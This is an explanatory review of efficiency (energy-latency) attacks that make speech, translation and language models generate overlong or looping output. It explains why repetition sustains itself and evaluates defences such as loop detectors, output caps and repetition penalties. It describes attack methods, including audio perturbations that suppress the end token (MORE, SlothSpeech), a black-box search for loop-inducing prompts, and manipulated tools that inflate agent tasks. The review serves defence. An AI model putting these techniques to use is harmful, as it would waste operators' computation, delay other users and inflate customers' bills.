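# Defences against inputs that make sequence models run too long

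## How an input can make a model run too long

An efficiency attack, which some researchers call an energy-latency attack, is an input made to increase the computation, delay or energy that a machine-learning model spends on it. The usual targets are speech recognisers, translators, image captioners and large language models. These are sequence models, which produce their output piece by piece, with no set length. An input that delays the end of the output can make one request use as much computation as dozens of ordinary ones. The operator then uses more processor time and electricity, other users may wait longer, and a customer charged by output length pays for unneeded text.

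To keep a model from running too long, developers can watch for loops while it is generating, change the rule that picks each word, screen prompts, filter audio and images, or train the model to stop properly. Which of these can work depends on what causes the overrun.

### Decoding, the end token and the cost of length

Sequence models process text as tokens. A common word is a single token, while a rarer word is split into several. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a long, obscure English word that becomes four tokens when spelt correctly and seven with a typing error.

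In autoregressive decoding, the model produces one token at a time, each depending on those before it. At step t, the model computes a probability p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) for every token in its vocabulary, where x is the input and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ is the output so far. The decoding rule then selects either the most likely token or a random one, weighted by probability. The vocabulary includes an end token, often written EOS, and generation stops when this token is selected. If it is never selected, decoding usually continues until it reaches the token cap, a fixed limit on the number of tokens generated for one request.

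Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, shows where the cost arises. Its encoder converts the audio into an internal representation once. Its decoder then runs once for every output token. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MORE*, an attack on Whisper, write out how the decoder's work grows with the number of output tokens ℓ and the number of audio time steps F. There are three terms:

- ℓ², because each new token attends to (that is, draws information from) all the earlier ones
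- ℓ × F, because each new token also attends to the encoded audio
- ℓ times the width of the network's inner layers

Doubling the output length quadruples the first term and doubles the other two. For transcripts of a few hundred tokens, the first term seems to matter little, presumably because the audio steps and the layer widths run into the thousands. When Gao and colleagues timed Whisper-large, the running time rose almost linearly with output length. Whisper also pads every clip shorter than 30 seconds to 30 seconds, so short clips all take the same amount of computation to encode, and their running times differ only with the length of the transcript. Language models can produce far longer outputs, so the first term should matter more for them.

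Measured delays fit this account. In *SlothSpeech*, Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023) attacked an open speech recogniser called Speech2Text and increased its average output 45-fold, from 22 tokens to 1,001, the cap they had set. The average delay rose 40-fold, from 218 milliseconds to 8.7 seconds.

Some recognisers lack this weakness. Haque and colleagues point out that models with a "static" decoder, such as the common CTC type, generate a set number of tokens and then delete the extra ones. An attacker therefore gains nothing by delaying an end token in these models.

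### From sponge examples to speech and language models

A sponge example is an input crafted to raise a neural network's energy use or delay. Shumailov and colleagues, who posted the idea in June 2020, observed that two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of work from a network. On image classifiers, which take pictures of a fixed size and return one label, their attack raised energy use by only 1 to 3 percent.

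Translators were another matter. One English-to-German model spent 8.6 joules of GPU energy on a natural input of 15 characters and 239 joules on a sponge example of the same length, about 28 times as much. A random string cost that model only 1.6 times the natural amount, so strangeness alone does not explain the effect. (The two versions of the paper's abstract disagree on the headline figure: one gives increases in energy of 10 to 200 times, the other about 30 times. The main tables of the 2021 text top out at about 41.)

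They also tested a deployed service, Microsoft's Azure translator, using only its response time to search for slow inputs of 50 characters. Some took up to 6 seconds, against an average of 1 millisecond for natural text, and their translations ran to thousands of characters. This 6,000-fold slowdown is a peak, measured against a very small baseline, on a system whose internals they could not see and which seemed to cache earlier answers. Still, the attack needed no access to the model itself. Rate limiting, the standard protection against floods of requests, can miss such an attack because the number of requests stays the same while each one takes more computation. As a defence, they proposed a cut-off on the energy or time that any single input may use.

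*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, sorts attacks on running models by what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and internal states, and a black-box attack does not. Most of the work that followed sponge examples was white-box, and much of it directly targeted the end token. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this work through two attacks on translation models, TranSlowDown in 2021 and NMTSloth in 2022. Both made tiny changes to a sentence to delay the end token, so that the translation ran towards its maximum length. NICGSlowDown, an attack on image captioning, followed in 2022. From 2024 onwards, researchers applied similar methods to large language models, models that answer questions about images, models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents that call outside tools.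 In one agent study that the survey cites, manipulated tools stretched a single task to more than 60,000 tokens.

The multiples reported in this literature cannot be used to rank attacks because the studies used different metrics, datasets and models, a problem Zhang and colleagues complain about in their survey. For example, the survey lists 80-fold for NMTSloth and eightfold for one attack through images.

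SlothSpeech extended these attacks to speech models in 2023. It uses the model's weights to compute a small disturbance that, when added to an ordinary recording, makes the end token less likely and a rival token more likely. The 40-fold delay reported in the abstract is for Speech2Text. Whisper slowed down far less. On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks, its average transcript grew from 23 tokens to 43 and its delay from 376 to 637 milliseconds. Random noise of broadly similar strength did not change Whisper's output length, which suggests that a recogniser can be quite robust to everyday noise and still be vulnerable to a disturbance optimised against it.

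### Loops, and long output that does not loop

Two requests can reach the same token cap in different ways. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them by whether the extra output still serves the original task and whether generation is still progressing controllably towards a stop.

When the task and the normal stopping behaviour both still control the output, the survey calls the problem "overthinking". The model stays on topic and would end normally, but it pads its answer with redundant reasoning or needless detail. For example, some reasoning models deliberate at length and repetitively over sums as simple as 2 + 3. When the task or the normal stopping behaviour no longer controls the output, the survey calls the problem "unbounded drift". This typically takes the form of a repetition loop, in which the model repeats the same or nearly the same passage until it reaches the token cap. Such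 loops tend to reinforce themselves once they have started.

For judging defences, it is more useful to distinguish repetition loops from loop-free overlong output, which is excessive but stays varied and on topic. This distinction only roughly matches the survey's categories of overthinking and unbounded drift. Unbounded drift also includes agents that keep setting each other new tasks, and text that wanders off topic without repeating. Overthinking can be quite repetitive, and it can turn into drift halfway through a response, in which case the survey classifies it by whatever mainly keeps the output going.

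The distinction between loops and other overlong output matters because a loop can be detected by its repetition. A loop detector checks output during generation and stops or restarts it if it is judged to be repeating. It can catch a sentence that appears for the tenth time, but not a 20,000-token chain of reasoning in which every step is new and none is necessary. Deciding that such output is excessive requires some idea of how long the answer should have been, and a hard question may need a long answer.

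### MORE: a loop induced through sound

MORE, which Gao and colleagues published in January 2026, is a looping attack. It adds a faint disturbance to a recording. The disturbance first pushes the transcript away from the spoken words, then lowers the probability of the end token and steers the decoder towards repeating what it has already written. In the main experiment, the speech was on average 35 decibels stronger than the disturbance, or about 56 times its amplitude. Citing earlier work, Gao and colleagues place that within the range generally considered inaudible, but they report no listening test of their own.

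They ran the attack on five sizes of Whisper, using 500 recordings from each of two collections. These are the averages for Whisper-base on LibriSpeech, where the word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words as a percentage of the words spoken:

| Input | Output tokens | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 21.77 | 4.90% |
| PGD, an attack on accuracy only | 31.65 | 88.73% |
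| SlothSpeech | 156.07 | 54.63% |
| MORE | 300.13 | 88.42% |

In the PGD row, which serves as a control, corrupting the transcript adds only about ten tokens, so most of MORE's extra length must come from the terms that target stopping and repetition. Larger models were not clearly more resistant, as Whisper-small averaged 214 tokens under MORE and Whisper-large averaged 301. In the sample transcripts, a phrase of a few words repeats 50 to 100 times.

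A further experiment, on the second collection, LJ-Speech, removed parts of the attack one at a time. Without the repetition term, the average output fell from 297 tokens to 121, still more than six times the clean length. The repetition term alone produced the most awkward result for a defender. Output stayed long, at 270 tokens, while the word error rate was 7 percent, close to the 5 percent for clean audio. Gao and colleagues count this as a failed attack on accuracy, but they scored only as much of the transcript as the reference text covers. The output was therefore a nearly correct transcript followed by a long run of surplus text, which a defender would not catch by checking whether the opening words make sense.

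The paper estimates that MORE multiplies Whisper's computation by 9.7 to 13.7, depending on model size. The true multiples are probably somewhat lower, because the paper calculates computation as the number of output tokens times twice the number of parameters, which omits the encoder's fixed computation. The paper's figure for SlothSpeech, 156 tokens, is also far above the 43 that Haque and colleagues reported for Whisper on the same collection. The two teams used different settings, and the 2023 paper does not give the size of its Whisper model. A defence tested against SlothSpeech may therefore have faced a weak attack or a fairly strong one.

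All of this evidence comes from white-box attacks in the laboratory. Gao and colleagues used the model's weights, which anyone can download for Whisper, and did not try to attack a deployed product.

Their paper proposes three defences in one sentence of its ethics statement: "repetition/loop detectors" during decoding, band-limiting of the audio, and adversarial training aimed at failures of the end token and at repetition. Band-limiting removes frequencies outside a chosen range before the model receives the audio. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs crafted to make it fail, paired with the correct behaviour. The paper tests none of them and leaves defences against MORE to future work.

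The first defence has an obvious rationale, since MORE's transcripts are so blatantly repetitive. The paper alone gives less support for band-limiting. MORE limits the loudness of its disturbance but not its frequencies, so there is no particular reason to expect the harmful part to fall outside the range that speech needs. Adversarial training at least addresses the stopping failure itself, but it is unclear whether it would work against attacks absent from the training set.

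### What to measure in a defence

Zhang and colleagues recommend that studies report output length, delay, processor and memory load, and throughput, which is the number of requests a system completes in a given time. These figures show how much harm an attack does and how much of it a defence removes, but they do not directly show how the defence affects everyone else. Five further measures cover both the protection a defence gives and its effect on others.

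**Recall and false positive rate.** Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. Neither means much without the other, because attacks are probably rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack, and a detector has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 95 of the 100 attacks but also 1,998 legitimate requests, about 21 for every attack it stops. A single accuracy score can hide this problem, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9 percent of the same requests.

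Filters, altered decoding rules and retrained models raise no alarms, so their nearest equivalent to recall is the share of attack inputs whose output no longer exceeds a stated length.

Any delay that a defence adds affects every legitimate request, even if no attack ever comes. Based on the timings in SlothSpeech, Whisper takes roughly 13 milliseconds for each additional token. A check that took 1 millisecond per token would slow that decoder by about 8 percent, while a check that ran once per request might go unnoticed.

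**Loss of quality on normal inputs.** Some legitimate output repeats, such as a song's chorus, a table full of zeros, or the transcript of a speaker who says the same thing three times. A defence that cuts such output short, or a filter that muffles consonants, makes results on normal inputs worse, and counting stopped attacks does not measure this loss. For speech, the natural measure is the word error rate on clean recordings with the defence switched on.

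An average over a set of test attacks understates how much output an attacker can still force, because an attacker who finds one input that gets through can send it repeatedly. The simplest defence is a single cap on output tokens. Among the clean LibriSpeech recordings that Haque and colleagues used, Whisper's longest transcript had 98 tokens and the average had 23, so a cap that spares all of those recordings still allows an attacker about four times the average output. A cap tied to the length of each clip could be tighter. A loop detector that needed 60 tokens to recognise a loop would limit looping attacks to about 2.6 times the average. But an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, might produce long output that never repeats, and it could then reach the cap however good the detector's recall on loops.

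## Why loops sustain themselves, and what that implies for defences

An attack only has to start a repetition loop, because the repeated text stays in the context the model uses to predict its next token and makes further repetition more likely. The stronger this effect is, the sooner a defence has to intervene and the more strongly it has to counteract the repetition.

### Each repeat makes the next more likely

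Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect by feeding a language model the same sentence over and over. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. Their model had 750 million parameters and had learned from Wikipedia articles. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and calculated three averages for the nth repeat:

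- TPₙ, the average probability of the sentence's tokens
- IPₙ, the share of tokens that are more probable than they were in the first copy
- WRₙ, the share of tokens that are more probable than in the first copy and also the most probable of the whole vocabulary, so that greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) would write them

After a single repeat, IP₁ was above 90 percent in all three sets, including the random strings. All three averages then rose with further repeats before levelling off. The rise was faster for sentences with a higher initial probability. Greedy decoding favours likely sentences, so its output is especially prone to looping.

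Xu and colleagues suspect that the model learns a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words the last time they appeared. It does not learn this from back-to-back repeats of whole sentences in human text, because only 0.02 percent of the sentences in its training data are such repeats.

The experiment supplied the repeats by hand, so it shows what happens once a loop has begun, not how often loops begin. It did not track the end token's probability either, but because the probabilities at each step add up to 1, the end token has a probability of at most 0.01 when the repeated token has 0.99.

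### Words that many others lead to

An older theory looks for the cause in language itself. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, simplify the model until each word depends only on the word before it. Let n be the number of words and B the table whose entry Bᵢⱼ is the probability that word j follows word i, leaving out the end token. The probability of returning from word i to word i in k steps is then the ith diagonal entry of Bᵏ. A repetition needs the same circuit twice, which squares that probability, and Fu and colleagues replace the square with the ith diagonal entry of B²ᵏ, which is at least as large. After averaging over possible paths, they define the "average repetition probability" as

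R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Despite its name, R can exceed 1. Under greedy decoding every word has exactly one successor, so ζn = 1 and the sum can grow without limit.

Their best-known result is an upper bound on R:

R ≤ ‖B²‖* / minᵢ {ζn − ½(outᵢ + inᵢ)}

Here ‖B²‖* measures the table's overall size, and outᵢ and inᵢ are the sums of row i and column i of B². The bound holds under a technical condition on B². A word's column sum is its "inflow", the total probability with which other words lead to it. High inflow shrinks the denominator and raises the bound. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition occurs because too many words lead to the same word. Raising the probability of the end token lowers the bound.

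A high upper bound allows a lot of repetition but does not prove that any occurs, and later tests found evidence against inflow as the cause. Fu and colleagues had reduced repetition by merging high-inflow word pairs into single vocabulary items. Li, Lan, Fu and colleagues retested this remedy in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023). Merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive in the training text worked about as well as merging all of them, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs did not help.

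Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, reached a similar result without training any models. He showed 17 models only two tokens at a time, always took the most likely next token, and recorded where 96 random starts ended up. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, the most common endpoint ranked in the top tenth of the vocabulary for inflow. But its inflow was typically only at the 32nd percentile when compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, so the endpoints were simply common tokens.

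His census also distinguishes reaching a token from staying on it. Most models in the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, which were trained on the same text, ended up at the newline token more often than at any other. Pythia models then repeated it forever. In one GPT-Neo model, 54 percent of starts ended up at the newline, but none stayed there. Inflow might explain why a model reaches a token, but a loop also requires the model to stay on it.

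Xu and colleagues object to the one-word memory. In such a model, "oranges" is exactly as likely after the tenth "love" as after the first, so self-reinforcement cannot occur. Fu and colleagues extend their result to longer memories, but only by assuming that each step's probabilities differ from B by small random amounts that average to zero. In a loop, the differences all make repetition more likely, so they don't average to zero and the assumption fails.

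### Why a fixed window must loop

A more general argument does not depend on facts about language. Suppose that a fixed rule determines each new token from the last w tokens alone, and that the vocabulary has V tokens. Let cₜ be the last w tokens at step t.

1. Only Vʷ different contexts exist.
2. Among any Vʷ + 1 consecutive contexts, two must be the same. Call them cᵢ and cⱼ, with i < j.
3. The same context gives the same next token, so cᵢ₊₁ = cⱼ₊₁, then cᵢ₊₂ = cⱼ₊₂, and so on. From step i onwards, the output repeats every j − i tokens.

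If the end token has not appeared by step j, it never will. For example, take two tokens, a and b, and a window of two. Suppose the rule writes b after aa or ab, and a after bb or ba. Starting from aa, the output is aabbaabb…, which visits all four contexts before it repeats, so the bound of Vʷ can be reached.

The bound is too large to be useful in practice. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1's, a two-token window already allows 16 billion contexts, and a 16-token window allows about 10⁸². Even if contexts came up at random, the first repeat with a 16-token window would take about 10⁴¹ steps. Real loops start after tens or hundreds of tokens, so a shortage of contexts cannot be the cause.

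Widening the window also changes which loops appear. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested six models from random starts. When the models saw two tokens at a time, between 22 and 70 percent of runs ended in a single token repeated forever. When they saw 16 tokens, no runs ended this way for four of the six models. By the argument above, those runs must still end in some longer cycle, but possibly long after any token cap.

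Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2024) show in *Non-Halting Queries* when a loop that has already appeared is certain to last. Suppose the output has b tokens of preamble and then a cycle of c tokens. They prove that, under greedy decoding with a window of w tokens, the output never ends if and only if the cycle is still intact at token b + c + w. This also follows from step 3, because at token b + w the window contains only the cycle, and c tokens later it contains exactly the same tokens, so a context has repeated. This waiting time grows linearly with w, whereas the general bound grows exponentially.

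### What growing contexts and sampling change

The window is rarely full in ordinary use. When Hammouri and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the window held 128,000 tokens, but the service cut off output at 4,096. Until the window fills, each context is one token longer than the last, so no context can occur twice and step 2 fails. The theorem therefore does not prove that their GPT-4o loops were endless, and the tests showed only that the loops ran to the cap. The team induced such loops with 97 of 100 random words on GPT-4o and 19 of 100 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both 2024 models.

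Self-reinforcement presumably sustains a loop in a growing context. GPT-4o's probabilities fit this account. When it repeated one word in a loop, the word's probability approached 1, and the occasional dips became shallower and further apart.

Sampling breaks the argument in a different way, because the same context can now lead to different tokens. Temperature controls the randomness. Zero gives greedy decoding, and higher values make unlikely tokens more probable. If every token keeps some probability, a model with a fixed window will eventually draw the end token, but this can take a long time. A loop with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking at each token has a 37 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 tokens. If the chance of breaking is 1 in 100,000, that rises to 99 percent.

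Many services also use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p and discards the rest. Hammouri and colleagues note that once every token in a cycle has a probability above p, sampling discards all the alternatives, including the end token. Decoding is then greedy again, whatever the temperature. They say p is typically between 0.8 and 1, and self-reinforcement could raise the probabilities of a loop's tokens above the lower end of that range.

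*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on repetition in compressed models, distinguishes the probability of entering a loop from the probability of staying in it. Randomness seems to be better at preventing loops than at ending them. In one of Hammouri and colleagues' tests at temperature 1, the prompt produced a loop in only about 4 of 10 attempts, but those loops persisted. One continued past 250,000 tokens, about 30 times the length of the window.

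Loops also arise without an attacker. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds that every tested reasoning model loops at low temperatures. Smaller models in a family loop more, and most models loop more on harder mathematics problems.

### The parts of a model that copy

Other researchers have looked for the cause by switching off parts of the network. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They looked for neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, that were more active in the 30 tokens after a repetition began than in the 30 before. The strongest of these "repetition neurons" became more active as the repetition went on.

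Switching off such neurons at the start of the repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent at the best settings. Amplifying them caused repetition in texts that had not repeated before. One model finished its current sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention, which suggests that these neurons promote copying in general. Amplifying random neurons also caused many repetitions, though fewer, so general disruption can start a loop too. Hiraoka and Inui leave about 70 percent of the repetition unexplained.

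In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied induction heads as well as repetition neurons. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. Models use the same ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, so they also tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could still recognise patterns such as XHXH after seeing ten labelled examples.

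| Switched off | Repetitive output | Patterns recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3% of induction heads | Sharp drop | 53 to 77 points lower |
| Repetition neurons, last layers | Up to 40% lower | 38 to 68 points lower |
| Repetition neurons, middle layers | Lower | 2 to 7 points lower |

Removing more than 3 percent of the heads brought some of the repetition back. The middle layers offer the best trade-off. Switching off 250 neurons there lowered BLEU, a standard translation score, by at most about one point, while switching off 250 in the last layers lowered it by up to 12.

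Yao and colleagues, in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), adjusted features, patterns of activity spread over many neurons. Amplifying repetition features caused more repetition in GPT2-small than in the larger Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Switching the features off helped mainly on questions that had produced a lot of repetition.

These parts may not cause every loop. According to Mahaut and Franzon's *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), as Vera Zúñiga quotes it, copying that the prompt calls for relies on a dedicated network of attention heads, while naturally occurring repetition has no defined circuit. A defence that monitors or disables one mechanism could therefore miss loops caused by the other.

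### What this means for a defender

A loop detector can wait for more evidence before acting, because a loop that has taken hold tends to continue. Hiraoka and Inui counted a text as repetitive if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. A detector using that rule would let through about 2 percent of a 4,096-token cap before it acted. Waiting longer would also reduce false alarms on legitimate repetition, such as a song's chorus, which soon gives way to new text. However, the rule misses cycles longer than 45 tokens, because three occurrences don't fit into 100 tokens. Hammouri and colleagues saw cycles of more than 20 tokens and expect long ones to be harder to catch. If the cap is shorter than the model's context window, a detector can't be certain that a loop will continue, so any practical detector will sometimes be wrong. A detector could also use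 the model's internal activity, an approach that researchers have tried in laboratory tests.

A penalty on repeated tokens has to outweigh the model's preference for them, which grows as the loop continues. Models give each token a score, and at temperature 1 the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.5 and its best rival 0.1, subtracting more than about 1.6 from the repeated token's score puts the rival ahead. Later in the loop, when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.001, the penalty has to exceed about 6.9. The ceiling that Xu and colleagues found suggests that some finite penalty would be enough, but one that large could damage legitimate repetition. A smaller penalty can work early in the loop, but the rival may be another word rather than the token that ends the output, so breaking the loop does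 not necessarily stop generation. Xu and colleagues instead trained the model to make each repeat less likely than the last.

Disabling the copying machinery looks like a poor defence on its own. The reductions of 25 to 40 percent were measured on ordinary text generated with greedy decoding, with no attacker trying to sustain the loop. All these measurements also come from text models. MORE's Whisper transcripts seem to show the same effect in speech, but that is an inference from how they look.

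None of this theory explains overlong output that doesn't loop. Fu and colleagues count returns to the same word, Xu and colleagues start from a sentence that has already repeated, and the guaranteed eventual cycle would begin far too late to matter. Zhang and colleagues find only "partial clues" about why models overthink, partly because there is no sharp line between needless and normal reasoning. Loops may also become a smaller part of the problem. Hammouri and colleagues cite work by Ivgi and others in which larger and longer-trained models, when unsure, shifted from repeating themselves to rambling and then to making things up. This shift is far from complete, since some reasoning models still loop on hard problems.

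## Laboratory tests of loop detectors

Checking the model's output for repeated tokens takes the least computation of any way to catch a loop. This kind of detector needs no access to the model's internals, so the same code works on any model. Other detectors read the model's probabilities or its internal activity. These signals can change before the text visibly repeats, but usually only the operator can see them.

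### Finding a repeated block

An exact-block detector checks whether the output ends in k consecutive copies of the same block. It keeps a counter for each block length p up to some limit. The counter goes up by one when a new token matches the token p places earlier, and resets to zero otherwise. When the counter reaches (k − 1) × p, the output ends in k copies, because every token after the first copy has matched.

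Take the output "Press the red key the red key the red key", with each word as one token, and suppose that three copies count as a loop. This is the counter for blocks of three tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Press | the | red | key | the | red | key | the | red | key |
| Counter | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

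The counter for three-token blocks reaches (3 − 1) × 3 = 6 at the tenth token, and the detector stops the output. The counters for one- and two-token blocks stay at zero because no token matches either of the two before it.

These counters require one comparison per block length for each new token. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, look for blocks of up to 400 tokens, which would require 400 comparisons per token with these counters. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce a token, so the check adds a negligible amount of computation.

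A rule like this should catch the looping Whisper transcripts that MORE produced, but it fails when each copy differs slightly. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a numbered list that had collapsed into repetition. The line number changed on every line, and the last word switched between "Minor" and "Major". A check for exact token repetition missed this loop, but a second check for repeated text fragments caught it.

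### Repeated phrases and falling entropy

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram detector counts how often each n-gram has occurred in the output, so it can count repeats that aren't adjacent. If it keeps the counts in a lookup table, each new token requires one update, however long the output is. Without the table, the detector would have to compare each new n-gram with every earlier one, and the total work would grow with the square of the output length.

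*Pangu Embedded* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a loop detector that reduces computation by checking only a local window and running only once every so many tokens. The window is local because the model mostly repeated phrases it had written recently. The detector compares two sets of n-grams by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two sets combined. Two passages with 20 different n-grams each, 15 of them shared, score 15/25, or 0.6. If the score is above a threshold, the system inserts a one-sentence instruction for the model to check its answer for repetition.

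A detector that looks for repeated n-grams is more likely to miss a loop with small variations when n is large, because one changed token changes every n-gram that contains it. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), which describes an attack on models that take images, tested a filter for n-grams repeated more than five times. The filter caught 68 percent of 50 looping outputs with n = 3 but only 36 percent with n = 7. Short n-grams also repeat more often in ordinary text, so a smaller n causes more false alarms.

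*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses Hiraoka and Inui's rule of three evenly spaced copies, but also requires at least 50 non-repetitive tokens before the second copy begins. This condition suits research because it yields clean examples of loops that start late, but a live detector that used it would miss an output that loops from its first words.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

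H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits when one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01. Xu and colleagues found that each repeat makes the next more likely, so entropy should fall as a loop continues. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in two reasoning models. Entropy kept fluctuating in normal output but dropped sharply towards zero at the start of a loop.

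Computing the entropy also takes little compute, since it needs only one pass over the vocabulary for each token. But entropy is low whenever the next token is predictable, for example when a model copies a quotation. Duan and colleagues used entropy to describe loops but built their detector on other signals, so they report no recall or false positive rate for an entropy threshold.

### RecurrentDetector, step by step

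Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Loop*, trained a detector on the model's internal activity. To collect loops, they built RecurrentGenerator, an automated search that works without the model's weights. It tries short strings of random tokens, keeps those that lead to the longest and most self-similar outputs, and combines them into new ones. Across eight models, including GPT-4o, it found 2,388 inputs that caused loops. It needed 272 attempts per input on average, against 1,679 for random strings. The true gap is larger, because random strings caused no loops in either GPT-4o model within 5,000 attempts, and the average of 1,679 only works out if each failure counts as 5,000.

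Yu and colleagues treated any output that reached a cap of 2,000 tokens as a loop. More than 99.7 percent of the replies in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, are shorter than that. They also read 800 of the outputs and found repetition in all of them, so their labels are probably sound.

RecurrentDetector then works as follows:

1. **Activation states.** Every layer of the model contains thousands of neurons. For each token, the detector writes 1 for a neuron that is active and 0 for one that isn't.
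2. **Pairwise similarity.** It compares the states of every two tokens and takes the share of positions that agree. The states 10110 and 10011 agree in three places out of five, so their similarity is 0.6.
3. **Maximum similarity.** For each token, it keeps only the highest similarity to any other token. In looping outputs the average of this value peaked above 0.95, while in other outputs it stayed around 0.85.
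4. **Features.** It lists these maxima in sorted order and again in the order of the text. Maxima of 0.97, 0.84 and 0.96 would give 0.84, 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.84, 0.96. The sorted half shows how many tokens have a near-double, and the unsorted half shows where they are.
5. **Classification.** A small network with three layers turns the features into a probability that the output is looping.
6. **Timing.** The checks start once the output reaches 400 tokens and run again after every further token. If the classifier reports a loop, generation stops.

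Yu and colleagues chose 400 tokens because 78 percent of ShareGPT replies are that length or shorter. Most ordinary replies therefore end before the detector could wrongly stop them.

At 400 tokens, the two lists together hold 800 values, but Yu and colleagues give the classifier's input size as 120, which would fit only 60 tokens. They do not explain how they shorten the lists or how a fixed-size input handles a growing output, so another team could not rebuild the detector from the description alone.

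### What the averages hide

The test covered six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and 3,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were ordinary prompts from ShareGPT, 1,200 were random strings that had failed to cause a loop, and 1,200 were strings that had succeeded. Yu and colleagues trained the classifier on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. They report an average accuracy of 95.24 percent and a false positive rate of 2.59 percent, but the results differ widely between models:

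| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 100.0% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 98.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-13B | 97.1% | 3.8% | 96.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 91.6% | 5.2% | 93.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 60.0% | 2.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama2-13B | 50.0% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Average | 82.9% | 2.6% | 95.2% |

On Llama2-13B, the detector missed half of the loops but was still 95 percent accurate. The published rates imply that only about 9.6 percent of that model's test outputs were loops, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been 90 percent accurate.

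The samples also appear to have been small. If the reported rates come from a single split of the data, the smallest counts that fit them are 4 loops caught out of 8 for Llama2-13B, 12 out of 20 for Llama2-7B, and 26 out of 26 for Vicuna-v1.5-7B. With 4 out of 8, a 95 percent confidence interval for recall runs from about 16 to 84 percent. It is therefore uncertain how badly the detector performs on Llama 2, but there is little reason to trust the average of 83 percent for any particular model, so an operator who runs only one model needs that model's figure.

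Yu and colleagues suggest that the detector works better on newer models because their internal activity is more consistent. The Vicuna models fit this explanation poorly, because the detector caught nearly all of their loops even though the paper describes them as tuned versions of the first Llama, which is older than Llama 2.

All the looping test inputs were also strings of random tokens, so the experiment shows that the detector can recognise loops that begin with nonsense. It did not test loops that begin with an ordinary question, though these may look similar inside the model.

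### What the 0.36 milliseconds include

Yu and colleagues report an average inference time of 0.36 milliseconds for RecurrentDetector, compared with 14 to 25 milliseconds per token for GPT-4o. The detector could not run on GPT-4o, because it needs the model's internal states, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. If the figure covers a complete check, the detector would slow generation at that speed by about 1 to 3 percent.

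They do not say whether the figure includes computing the similarities, which takes far more computation than running the classifier. The classifier has 120 inputs and only about 9,000 weights, while the similarities involve every neuron. Llama2-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 of these neurons in each, so every token yields 352,256 zeros and ones. Checking one new token against 400 earlier ones takes 141 million comparisons, and computing all pairs from scratch takes about 28 billion.

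The smaller number is manageable, since a processor can compare 64 zeros and ones in a single step. An efficient program might do everything in 0.36 milliseconds. But Yu and colleagues write only that they compute the similarities "iteratively", which could mean either method. Until someone times the whole process, 0.36 milliseconds is best read as the time the classifier takes.

### When most alarms are false

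Loops are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in this test. If one in 1,000 checked requests loops, then 100,000 checked requests include 100 loops, and the detector stops 83 of them at its average recall of 0.83. At its false positive rate of 2.59 percent, it also stops 2,587 of the 99,900 legitimate requests, so only about 3 percent of the stopped requests are real loops. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08 percent.

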